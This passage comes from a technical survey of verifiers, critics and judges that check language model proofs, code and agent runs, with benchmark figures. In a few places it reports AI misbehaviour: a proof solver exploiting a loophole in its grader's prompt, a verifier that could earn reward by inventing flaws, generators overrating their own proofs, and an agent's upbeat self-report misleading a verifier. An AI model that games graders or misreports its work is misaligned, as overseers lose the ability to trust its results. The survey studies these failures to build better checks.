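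The team also tested people working with the critic. Reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They found more problems than reviewers working alone but were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone. They made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone but more than unaided reviewers. They often deleted comments and less often added them, so they contributed largely by filtering out bad comments.

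OpenAI then ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one person had already rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic was useful for choosing which answers to recheck, but most of its reports did not lead to a much lower rating.

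These results come from short pieces of code that don't require searching through a large project, and the inserted bugs differ from the ones models make. McAleese and colleagues also say that the rate of invented bugs was still quite high after training reduced it.

### Solving, checking and repairing proofs

A mathematical proof may have no final answer to compare with a key, so a verifier has to check the reasoning itself. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) built a loop for International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems in which the same language model writes, checks and repairs the proof, with a different prompt for each job.

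1. The model writes a proof. The prompt asks for rigour and allows it to report a partial result if it can't finish.
2. It reviews and improves its own work. The first attempt often uses up the model's whole reasoning budget, and this step provides a new one.
3. In the role of verifier, it goes through the proof line by line and writes a report, without trying to fix anything. A critical error is a false statement or a broken inference. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a sufficient argument. After a gap, the verifier assumes the step is true and continues. After a critical error, it skips whatever depends on the error and checks the rest.
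4. An optional review removes complaints that are mistaken.
5. The model revises the proof using the report, and the loop returns to step 3.
6. The system accepts a proof only if it passes five separate checks. It gives up if serious problems keep appearing.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the loop solved the first five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad but failed on the sixth. Choosing the best of 32 proofs had earned the same models between 21% and 38% of the points. MathArena, an independent evaluator, also ran the loop on a 2025 competition for university students, where it raised Gemini's score from 57.7% to 94.5%.

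Huang and Yang observed that the verifier seldom missed a critical error, though they did not measure its accuracy. It missed many in a test by Luong and colleagues on 30 harder, olympiad-style problems, which Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) cite in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*. For 28 of the problems, the loop produced a proof that passed all five of its own checks. A grader with a reference solution judged most of those proofs completely wrong, and human experts gave the loop's proofs only 24% of the points.

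Repeating a check removes occasional oversights but does little about consistent ones. If a verifier misses a particular error 20% of the time, the error has about a 0.03% chance of surviving five independent checks. If it misses the error 90% of the time, the chance is 59%. The loop also makes consistently missed errors more likely, because each revision addresses the problems the verifier flags, and the process stops when it flags none. Dang and colleagues call this a cognitive well, in which the solver and the grader converge on the same wrong proof. They also found that the solver had been exploiting a loophole in the grader's prompt.

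Their remedy is to take the doubtful claim out of the proof. The model states each missing step as a separate conjecture, and copies of the model that have not seen the proof try to prove or disprove the conjecture. A disproof gives the solver feedback that its approach was wrong. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this pipeline more than doubled the expert-graded score of Huang and Yang's loop at about a tenth of the cost. With the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored 87.6% on the same 30 problems for about $9 each.

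In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier to score proofs, rewarding it for matching experts' scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. But the verifier could earn the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and reporting flaws that did not exist. The team therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems were real. Including its assessment in the reward raised the meta-verifier's average quality rating of the reports from 0.85 to 0.96, without making the proof scores less accurate.

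As is common with unaided self-critique, when the generator was asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues made honest self-assessment part of the generator's reward, with a weight of 0.24 against 0.76 for the proof itself. For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and checked each 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks.

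Experts graded the results. The system solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. For every problem it fully solved, its proof passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified real flaws in its own work. This is much better evidence for a verifier than Huang and Yang's observations, though it covers only 24 competition problems. Dang and colleagues estimate that the system could cost up to $3,000 per problem.

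### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker such as Lean or Coq is an ordinary program that tests whether every step of a proof follows by the rules, so the final check does not need a language model. However, the proof has to be in a formal language, and translating it is difficult. In *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025), language models translated solutions to MATH problems into Coq. Only 2% to 7% of the resulting verdicts were right, presumably more because of failed translations than bad mathematics.

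Zhou and Zhang proposed a compromise called MATH-VF. A model translates the solution into a simpler formal language that resembles ordinary mathematical writing, and a critic then checks each step using a computer algebra program and a logic solver. The critic's verdicts were right 92% to 96% of the time, compared with 88% to 91% for a critic without tools. Because 89.5% of DeepSeek-V3's solutions were correct, accepting all of them would have been about as accurate as using the critic without tools, which judged 89.5% of them correctly.

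By 2026, models could help people write formal proofs of research mathematics. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports a correct Lean proof of a previously open conjecture. A proof checker would reject a mistake such as a wrong sign, unless the mistake was already in the formal statement.

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant, which is the main limit of the method. For example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 in Lean if both are natural numbers, so a formula can look right and mean something else. A proof may also contain the command "sorry", which makes Lean accept a claim without proof, or add an unproved assumption as an axiom. A simple program can find both, but somebody who understands the problem has to compare the statement with the original question.

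Sorani and colleagues describe the Ramanujan Challenge, a contest held in July and August 2026 with eight number theory problems whose proofs were unpublished and two open conjectures. It drew 228 submissions, with 4,802 pages of written proofs and over a million lines of code. To help with grading, the organisers built a pipeline that runs the code, tries to build any Lean files and lists commands such as "sorry". One agent then summarises the written proof and looks for problems, and another does the same for the code without seeing the proof. A third compares the two summaries before a model gives its verdict.

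The organisers tested Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna as graders, with and without the pipeline, on similar budgets. The graders and human experts each rated the work as correct, partial or seriously flawed.

| | Written proofs, model alone | Written proofs, with pipeline | Code, model alone | Code, with pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human verdicts | 66.2% | 63.3% | 54.2% | 63.3% |
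| Verdicts that wrongly said "correct" | 7.1% | 4.9% | 23.6% | 11.7% |

On code, the pipeline halved the number of wrong acceptances. Without it, the models agreed with the experts no more often than a grader that always answered "partial". On written proofs, the pipeline made the models stricter, and they marked down 35.8% of correct proofs, up from 28.4%.

The pipeline may be no worse as a gate for written proofs, despite its lower agreement. If a gate accepts only proofs the model marks correct, then by these figures about 80% of accepted proofs were right without the pipeline and 84% with it. However, the pipeline also sends more correct proofs back to a person.

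The pipeline may have helped with code but not with written proofs because running code gives a grader new evidence, while a summary of a proof only restates it. Sorani and colleagues did not test the pipeline's parts separately, however. The human verdicts are also an imperfect standard, because only one expert judged each part of a submission, and the experts had seen the same kind of AI-written summaries for everything except the Lean code.

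No submission whose Lean code contained "sorry" or a similar shortcut had its code judged correct. Of the other submissions with Lean code, 58% had code judged correct. The rest could fail because the code didn't compile, proved only part of the result or used definitions that didn't match the problem. The experts evaluated four Lean submissions on the first open conjecture. One was a complete and correct proof, one proved only partial results, and the other two never formally stated the conjecture.

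## Selecting among an agent's runs and actions, from 2024

Most of the candidates so far were single texts, such as solutions, short programs or proofs. An agent's run is much longer and usually leaves changed files rather than a short answer. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected successful programming runs that averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens. They put the usual price of one attempt by a leading model at a dollar or more. Systems therefore choose among three, five or perhaps 26 runs, whereas Brown and colleagues could draw 10,000 solutions to a mathematics problem. Majority voting helps little because correct programs are rarely identical.

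Selecting among runs could still bring a large gain. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, pooled the runs on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found at least one success on 98.9% of its tasks. A system needs several runs of a task to get any of this gain. A gate on a single run can only pass or withhold that run, and Iyengar found that withholding runs lowered the number of issues resolved.

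### Verifiers for software agents

SWE-Gym is a set of 2,438 real programming tasks from 11 Python projects, each with tests that a program can run. Pan and colleagues used it to train an agent and an outcome verifier from the same 32-billion-parameter model. The verifier reads the task, the run and the final code change, or patch, and then predicts the word YES or NO. Its score is

P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

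It learned from 1,318 successful and 1,318 failed runs.

On SWE-bench Verified, the agent resolved 20.6% of the issues with one run. Submitting the run that the verifier scored highest raised this to 29.8% with eight runs and 32.0% with 16. At least one of the 16 runs succeeded on 42.8% of the issues, so the verifier achieved about half of the gain that a perfect selector would have.

The verifier did best when it was trained on the agent's own runs as well as runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With only the stronger models' runs, results levelled off at around 22%, hardly better than with no selection. A verifier apparently needs training on the kinds of mistakes its own generator makes.

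SWE-Gym's labels cover only the outcome of a run. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) compares outcome and process verifiers on 485 questions that require several tools, such as a web search followed by a calculation. It reports that the process verifier improved the accuracy of the top-ranked run by 19% for an ordinary model and 11% for a fine-tuned one. The result may not apply to changes in a large code project, because these questions have checkable final answers and a language model wrote the step labels for training.

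### Reading the patch and running tests

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared a verifier that reads the run with one that executes the code. The agent produced 26 runs for each issue in SWE-bench Verified. The reading verifier worked much like Pan and colleagues'. For the executing verifier, a second agent explored the project and wrote tests for the bug. The system first kept the patches that passed the most existing project tests, which show whether a patch breaks something that used to work. It then ranked those patches by how many of the new tests they passed.

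| How the system chose among 26 runs | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| One run, no selection | 34.4% |
| Reading the patch only | 37.6% |
| Reading the run and the patch | 42.8% |
| Existing and generated tests | 43.7% |
| Reading, plus existing tests | 47.4% |
| Reading, plus existing and generated tests | 51.0% |
| Perfect selection | 64.4% |

Running a test gives direct evidence about a patch, but many of the generated tests were uninformative. Some passed even on the original buggy code, and others failed on the correct fix because the test itself had a bug. For most issues, fewer than a fifth of the tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked wrong ones, so many patches tied. For a small number of issues, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning they passed a wrong patch and failed a correct one.

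The reading verifier seldom produces ties, because its score can take any value between 0 and 1. However, the agent's own account can mislead it. In one failed run on the mathematics library SymPy, the passages that most influenced the verifier's YES included the agent's remarks "Great! The fix works" and "Ensured edge cases are handled". Jain and colleagues also cite the drop from 42.8% to 37.6% when the verifier was given only the patch. This is weaker evidence of the problem than they suggest, because a run also contains error messages and test results that a good reviewer would want to see.

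To combine the two, the system keeps only the patches with the highest reading scores and drops those that do worse on the existing tests. It then adds each remaining patch's reading score to the number of generated tests it passes. A patch that passes six tests with a reading score of 0.3 gets 6.3 and beats one that passes five with a score of 0.9. The verifier's reading score therefore mainly breaks ties between patches that pass the same number of generated tests. Discarding the patches with low reading scores first added 1.2 points, probably because it left fewer wrong patches that a toxic test could move up the ranking.

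The combination achieved 55% of the possible gain, compared with about 30% for either method alone. More than half of the improvement over reading came from the existing tests. Going from 16 to 21 runs raised the result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more attempts at writing tests raised it to 49.3%. Those attempts are also usually much cheaper than runs.

### LLM-as-a-Verifier

Training a verifier takes thousands of labelled runs, and the verifier may not work in another field. Kwok and colleagues instead prompt an ordinary language model, much like an LLM judge, but calculate its score differently. A judge normally outputs a single number. When they used such a judge to compare pairs of Terminal-Bench runs, 27% of the comparisons were ties.

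Their method averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. Suppose a judge gives one run a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another run a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. An ordinary judge that writes its most likely score would give both runs a 4. The weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6, so the first run ranks higher.

The full method repeats this for several criteria and several calls:

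R = (1/CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g) φ(v_g).

Here v_g is one of the G possible score tokens, p(v_g) is its probability and φ(v_g) is its numerical value. C is the number of criteria and K is the number of repeated calls for each. Kwok and colleagues used a 20-level scale, eight repeats and three criteria: whether the run meets the task's requirements, whether its output has the right form and whether its logs are free of signs of failure.

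In tests on pairs of one successful and one failed run, using 20 score tokens instead of one raised the share of correct choices from 73.1% to 77.5%. Repeating the scoring 16 times instead of once raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. The three criteria scored between 75.2% and 76.4% separately and 78.3% together. These gains overlap, so they can't be added up.

In one task, the agent had to make a slow database query faster without changing its results. The successful run waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. The failed run never made that comparison on the real database. Over 100 trials, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale preferred the successful run 12 times and gave the runs equal scores 88 times. Breaking those ties at random would have made it right about 56% of the time. Comparing expected scores picked the successful run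 69 times on the same scale and 77 times on the 20-level scale.

Comparing every pair becomes expensive as runs are added, since 20 runs make 190 pairs. The system therefore holds a tournament:

1. It arranges the runs in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbours. Every run appears once in the first position and once in the second, which offsets position bias.
2. The k runs with the best average results become "pivots".
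3. It compares every other run with each pivot, and the pivots with one another.
4. It submits the run with the best average result over all its comparisons.

This takes N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons for N runs and k pivots. With 20 runs and three pivots, that is 74 comparisons instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair. It saves little with five runs, which make only ten pairs. Each comparison also takes 24 calls if three criteria are repeated eight times, and each call has two whole runs as input.

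Kwok and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the validator in both tests below. The SWE-bench Verified candidates came from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5.

| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Five runs by GPT-5.5 | One run by each of three models |
| Average success of one run | 83.1% | 76.1% |
| Success of the selected run | 86.5% | 78.2% |
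| Coverage | 92.1% | 84.4% |
| Share of the available gain | 38% | 25% |

The last row divides the improvement from selection by the gap between one run and coverage. Selection gained 3.4 of a possible 9.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 2.1 of 8.3 on SWE-bench Verified. A developer could instead have used Claude Opus 4.5 alone, which resolved 76.8% of the SWE-bench issues. Selection improved on that result by 1.4 of a possible 7.6 points, or 18%.

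These gains over Opus alone are small, about three tasks out of 89 on Terminal-Bench and seven out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified. The Terminal-Bench gain does not seem to depend on one particular agent, though. In an earlier post, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) selected among five runs by Claude Opus 4.6, and success rose from 81.8% to 86.4%.

### Noise and bias

Repeating a judgment helps because some of its errors are random. If a single score has a systematic error b and random noise with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of an average of K independent scores is

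b² + σ²/K.

Sixteen repeats reduce the noise to a quarter and leave b unchanged. The successful run in the database task won 77 of 100 single comparisons, so an average over many of them would probably choose it almost every time. But Kwok and colleagues saw the gains from repeats shrink, which they attribute to biases that the repeated judgments share on harder examples.

Separate criteria can reduce bias from the wording of a single question, but they can't supply evidence that is missing from the record. Agent-as-a-Verifier, which its developers tested on the same runs, addresses this limit by inspecting the results directly.

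Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) independently tested LLM-as-a-Verifier in *SWE-Verifier* and found smaller gains. They used it to choose among three runs on SWE-bench Verified. Success rose from 75.5% to 75.9% for MiniMax-M2.7, well within the variation between repeated tests, and from 72.6% to 74.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Coverage was above 80% for both. Each model judged its own runs, the setup in which Lu and colleagues had found the smallest gains, so a different judge might have done better.

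### Reducing the cost of reading runs

Checking a set of runs can take more computation than producing them. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured this for DeepSWE-Preview, an open software agent whose selection process resembles R2E-Gym's. Generating 16 runs took about 850,000 tokens per issue, and checking them took about 1,035,000. About 827,000 of the checking tokens went to a verifier that read all 16 runs to decide which half to test.

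LatentSift replaces that first reading with information the agent has already computed. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The system averages these states at each step, separately for the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' results. It then compares them with stored states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed runs on other projects. For each state z, the margin is

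(distance from z to the nearest state in a failed run) − (distance from z to the nearest state in a successful run).

A positive margin means the step looks more like part of a successful run. Later steps count for more. The system ranks the runs separately on reasoning, tool calls and results, and uses each run's worst rank, so a run must do well on all three to score highly. A small trained scorer that also uses hidden states provides half of the final score. The higher-scoring half of the runs go on to the tests, and an ordinary verifier reads only those runs.

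This cut the total tokens used for checking by 62% for DeepSWE-Preview, to about 392,000 per issue, while the share of issues resolved rose from 59.3% to 60.1%. For two other agents, it cut the tokens used for checking by about half. The share of issues resolved rose from 46.6% to 47.7% for one and stayed at 54.2% for the other.

The first stage may be easy. When at least one of DeepSWE-Preview's 16 runs was correct, LatentSift kept a correct one 97.7% of the time and the reading verifier 97.4%, but discarding half the runs at random still kept one 93.2% of the time. For the R2E-Gym agent, keeping the runs with the fewest steps gave a final result of 47.6%, almost the same as LatentSift's 47.7%. Such a simple rule is worth trying first, especially as LatentSift works only with models whose hidden states are accessible.

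### Choosing before each action

Selecting among finished runs can't prevent any of them from going wrong. Kwok and colleagues propose using their score to monitor a run in progress, so that a person can pause it or undo its latest steps. In their tests, scores tended to rise with the number of steps in both successful runs (rank correlation 0.85) and failed runs (0.77), so a rising score is a poor sign that a run will succeed.

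A system can instead sample several possible actions at each step and have a validator choose one before the agent carries it out. This can stop a harmful command, and it needs only one copy of the environment. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that selecting among whole runs is often impractical outside benchmarks, because an agent working on a user's computer has no spare copies of it for other attempts.

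An agent can also try an action and then go back, but this requires saving and restoring the environment. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) covers environments where that isn't practical. It used a trained critic to judge proposed actions, and Bhandari and colleagues tested whether an ordinary language model could replace the critic.

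The drawback is that the extra sampling and checking happen at every step. Zou and colleagues estimate the cost of a run as

(1 − z){x[1 + αc(n − 1)] + y[1 + c(n − 1)] + c(x + βy)}.

An ordinary run costs x for the text the model reads and y for the text it writes. The system samples n actions at a fraction c of the steps. Rereading the same text costs α times as much as reading it the first time. The validator writes β times as much text as the agent, and better actions shorten the run by a fraction z of its steps.

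Suppose the total cost of reading is four times that of writing, rereading costs a fifth of the normal price, and the validator writes twice as much as the agent. Checking three actions at every step would then make a run of the same length cost 2.9 times as much, so the validator would have to eliminate 66% of the steps to break even. Zou and colleagues measured reductions of at most 17% for MiniMax and 19% for DeepSeek.

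Bhandari and colleagues tested the method on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with two agents. At each turn, a stronger model chose from a list of all the proposed actions the one it judged most likely to make progress. The success rates below are averages over two such selectors, and the last column counts only text the models wrote.

| Agent | Actions per turn | Tasks completed | Turns per run | Output tokens, relative to one action |
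|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 1 | 73.3% | 70 | 1 |
| | 4 | 77.9% | 41 | 3.6 to 3.9 |
| | 8 | 76.7% | 34 to 37 | 5.6 to 6.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 47.5% | 65 | 1 |
| | 4 | 52.8% | 40 to 41 | 5.2 to 5.7 |
| | 8 | 55.2% | 34 | 8.2 to 8.7 |

The selectors preferred actions that edited a file or ran a test over actions that only read something. They also preferred longer commands that did several things at once, which partly explains why the runs had fewer turns. On a set of harder tasks, far fewer runs got stuck repeating a failed command.

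The two agents improved for different reasons. Fewer of K2-Horizon's runs ran out of space for their own record or ended in an error, but about 20% still submitted a wrong result. Qwen's rate of wrong submissions fell from 44.9% to 34.6% with eight actions per turn. Selection therefore helped K2-Horizon, the stronger agent, mostly by preventing stalled runs, and did little about errors the agent had failed to notice.

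A developer with access to these selectors would probably do better to use one as the agent. Both scored over 80% on Terminal-Bench in public tests, though with a different harness. Bhandari and colleagues describe the experiment as more of a thought experiment than a practical method.

When the verifier is no stronger than the agent, training it seems to matter. In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) tested agents that do household tasks in simulators, such as finding a tennis racket and turning on a lamp. Using an ordinary model as the verifier did not improve results. They then had a language model invent realistic mistakes, such as trying to pick up the racket before finding it, and trained a verifier on them. This verifier started from the same 3-billion-parameter model as the agent, and it raised the success rate from 65% to 71% on one benchmark and from 44%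 to 49% on another.

### Deciding when to check

Zou and colleagues' SWE-Verifier reduces computation by checking alternatives only at selected steps. A small model with 4 billion parameters scores the action the agent proposes. If the score is above a threshold, the agent carries it out. Otherwise, the system samples more actions, the same model scores them all, and the agent carries out the one with the highest score.

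To train the small model, the team took 500 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and had both weak and strong models suggest actions at each step. They carried out the suggestions, and GPT-5.6 scored them given the results. The small model learned to predict an action's effect and its score without being given the result.

The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, with costs relative to an ordinary run. The costs exclude the small model, which Zou and colleagues treat as free to run.

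| Method | MiniMax-M2.7: resolved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: resolved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No validator | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Choice among three runs, LLM-as-a-Verifier | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| Every step, agent's own model as validator | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Every step, untrained small model | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| Selected steps, untrained small model | 76.9% | 1.20 | 73.6% | 1.17 |
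| Selected steps, SWE-Verifier | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |
| Perfect choice among three runs | 82.2% | 3.00 | 80.6% | 3.00 |

SWE-Verifier checked alternatives at fewer than 4% of the steps. It got the best result for MiniMax and nearly matched whole-run selection for DeepSeek at about a quarter of the cost. Its gain of 1.7 points for each agent is not much larger than the variation between repeated tests. The team also chose the MiniMax thresholds using 202 tasks from the same benchmark, which may inflate those results. The DeepSeek figures are better evidence because the team did not adjust the threshold for that model. Training added only 0.3 points for MiniMax and 0.7 for DeepSeek over the untrained small model, which means much of the benefit came from checking selectively.

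Checking more steps could lower the agent's success rate. With one version of the trained model as validator, the agent resolved 72.3% of the 202 tasks when the model checked 0.5% of the steps and 67.2% when it checked all of them. With no validator, the agent resolved 68.5%. Zou and colleagues suspect that the small model had learned to compare very different actions, while several samples from one agent often differ only slightly.

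An early experiment tested which steps are worth checking. Checking only the final steps before submission, 4% of the total, gave a success rate of 76.6%, while checking every fifth step gave 75.0%. Each figure comes from a single test, so the difference may be due to chance. Success fell to about 70% when the team told the agent that a validator would choose among its suggestions and asked it to make them diverse. Producing alternatives apparently interfered with how the agent explored and repaired the code.

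*Agent-Editing World Model* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that choosing the right steps matters. In its system, EditAct, a trained model labels each proposed action and rewrites any labelled unproductive, along with the reasoning behind it. This raised an agent's score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, from 40.9% to 48.1%, while rewriting the same share of actions at random raised it only to 44.1%. Random rewriting also produced less than half of the full gain on two other benchmarks. When the system only prompted the agent to try again after a bad label, the BrowseComp score fell to 36.2%, so rejecting an action helps only if something better replaces it.

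### Actions or whole runs

Sun and colleagues also compared selecting each action with selecting among whole runs. Both methods were baselines for EditAct, which outperformed them, so the team had no obvious reason to favour either. In both, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the selection, choosing among three actions at every step or among up to three finished runs. The figures are averages over six benchmarks of web search, terminal work and programming.

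| Agent | One run | Choice at every step | Choice among runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 28.5 | 35.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.5 | 38.9 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 42.2 | 45.4 | 45.6 |

The averages are close, but the better method depends on the kind of work. Whole-run selection did better for all three agents on both web-search benchmarks and on SWE-bench Pro, a set of long programming tasks in existing projects. Choosing at every step was at least as good for all three agents on both benchmarks for building a software project from scratch. On one of these, the smallest agent scored 33.4 when choosing at every step and 27.3 with whole-run selection.

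One plausible reason is that an early design mistake in a new project affects everything built on it. If all three runs contain such mistakes, choosing the best run at the end can't undo them. A web search often ends in a short answer, and three finished runs may give the validator different answers and evidence to compare.

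## Validators that inspect the result, from 2025

Most of the validators in the last section judged a run by its record. A validator can instead inspect the files, databases and programs that the agent changed. This takes more effort because the system has to keep or rebuild the agent's environment, but the check depends much less on what the agent wrote down.

### Agreement bias

Screenshots seem to be an easy compromise, since they show the screen without the agent's commentary. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested multimodal judges, which read images as well as text, on about 1,300 runs from VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks, and OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. Each judge received the task, the screenshots and the agent's actions, but none of the text the agent had written. Scripts with access to each environment's state supplied the reference verdicts.

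The judges accepted many failed runs, a tendency that Andrade and colleagues call agreement bias. One kind of task was to buy the cheapest product with a certain feature. The agent searched for the product, clicked the first result and put it in the cart, without sorting by price or completing the purchase. The judge accepted the run and wrote a justification. In another run, the judge approved an answer that nothing in the record supported.

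The usual remedies hardly helped. On VisualWebArena, one judge accepted 56% of failed runs when it gave an immediate verdict, 53% when it reasoned first and 52% by majority vote over several reasoned verdicts. Voting tended to repeat the mistake because fewer than half of the judge's sampled verdicts on failed runs were right. Choosing a judge from a different model family didn't remove the bias either. The bias was worse when the judge was weak or the agent was strong.

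Andrade and colleagues propose a remedy in which the judge first describes what a successful run should involve, given only the task and the opening screenshot. It then judges the full run with that description in its prompt.

| Judge | Right runs accepted | Wrong runs accepted | Right runs accepted, two steps | Wrong runs accepted, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96% | 66% | 90% | 49% |
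| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 60% | 92% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 45% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 86% | 22% | 85% | 13% |

The two-step method lowers the false-accept rate for every judge but also rejects a few more successful runs. Some of those rejections are defensible, because the scripts pass an agent that buys the first product it finds if that product happens to be the cheapest.

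Feedback from the two-step judge also helped agents complete more tasks. On VisualWebArena, an agent completed 45% of tasks alone, 46% with feedback from an ordinary judge and 54% with feedback from the two-step judge, which raised token use to 2.2 times that of the agent alone. On OSWorld, the rates were 22%, 24% and 27%. The two-step judge had no more evidence than the ordinary one, so at least part of agreement bias comes from how judges use the evidence they have.

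### Checking the application's own state

Some mistakes are nearly invisible in a screenshot. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications for *OpenComputer*, along with programs to check the results. These programs read saved files, query an application's database or check the running application's state. Each task has about seven checks on average.

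The researchers compared programmed checks and an LLM judge with human verdicts on 120 completed runs. The programmed checks matched the human verdict on 113 runs, and the judge matched it on 95. The judge searched the record for the steps most likely to contain evidence, looked at their screenshots and could request more. On individual checklist items it agreed with people 92.2% of the time, compared with 97.3% for the programmed checks, but a single wrong item can change the verdict on a whole task.

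One run shows why the judge fell behind. The agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent spreadsheet cells, but typed both words into one. On screen this looks almost the same as the correct result, but a program that reads the workbook can tell which cell contains each word. In a terminal, the decisive error message may have scrolled out of view.

Wei and colleagues improved the programs by comparing their verdicts with an LLM judge's on 450 simple practice tasks, and found 76 tasks on which the program was at fault. In the photo editor darktable, for example, a program looked for tags in the wrong database and incorrectly marked four requirements as unmet. Repairs raised the programs' agreement with people on the 120 runs from 85.2%, only about six points above the judge's, to 94.1%.

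The benchmark also favours programs because it leaves out 17 tasks with requirements that a program could not reliably check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the right two boxes. A judge that looks at the picture may do better there.

### Judges with tools

Developers can write checks for a benchmark in advance, but a user's request may need checks that nobody has written. An agent acting as judge can decide what to inspect. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried this on DevAI, a set of 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements, such as saving a chart in a particular folder. Their judge maps the project's files, finds and reads the ones relevant to a requirement, and decides whether the agent being judged met it.

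Three experts assessed the work of three coding agents, then debated their disagreements until they reached a consensus. For the agent OpenHands, the tool-using judge matched the consensus on 90.4% of requirements, while an LLM judge without these tools matched it on 60.4%. Before the debate, individual experts had matched it on an average of 85.7% of requirements.

Here the ordinary judge was too strict, the opposite of agreement bias. It judged that OpenHands had met 11.5% of the requirements, while the experts put the figure at 42.9%. A judge that always answered "not met" would therefore have agreed with the experts about 57% of the time. Without access to the right files, a judge can reject good work as well as accept bad work.

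Zhuge and colleagues added the judge's abilities one at a time. Agreement was 65.0% when the judge could only answer questions about the requirements, 76.0% with a map of the project, 82.2% when it could also read files and 90.4% when it could locate the relevant ones. A memory of earlier verdicts made the judge worse, because one mistaken verdict could lead to others. Judging all three agents' work took two hours and cost about $31, while the ordinary judge took 11 minutes and cost almost as much.

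*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, with 516 runs covering web searches, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, the team replayed each run's actions to recreate its final state for the judge to inspect. The results use F1, which combines the share of accepted outputs that are right with the share of right outputs that the judge accepts. With tools, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. For comparison, a judge that accepted everything would score 67 on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs.

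The benefit varied with the task. Tools added 31 points to GPT-5 mini's score on PowerPoint tasks but only two on database tasks. A better model can make up for missing tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, more than GPT-5 mini scored with them. Shi and colleagues, however, describe their tool-using judges as consistently better than the best ordinary judges.

### When the record leaves things out

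A validator that relies on the record is also vulnerable to changes in how the system keeps that record. Long-running agents summarise their history to save space, and an agent that delegates work may pass on only the result. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) measured how this affects seven models acting as validators by hiding some of the detail in recorded runs without changing what the agent had done.

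Of the verdicts that were correct with the original record, validators lost 31.0% when several operations appeared as one, 30.9% when a delegated agent's steps were hidden and 20.3% when a short marker replaced the early history. A verdict counted as lost if the validator switched to a wrong answer or gave no usable answer. Restoring the missing detail recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. Validators that judged directly were more likely to give wrong answers, while those that had to cite evidence more often declined to decide. Declining is sensible when the evidence is gone, so the loss rates somewhat overstate the harm.

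### Agent-as-a-Verifier

Agent-as-a-Verifier, the system by Sun and colleagues that inspects delivered files, combines several of these ideas. It sets the requirements without seeing the agent's account, checks them in the environment the agent left behind and withholds approval when evidence is missing. Models in six separate roles do most of the work:

1. An extractor lists the claims in the agent's record and final answer, and notes which claims depend on which.
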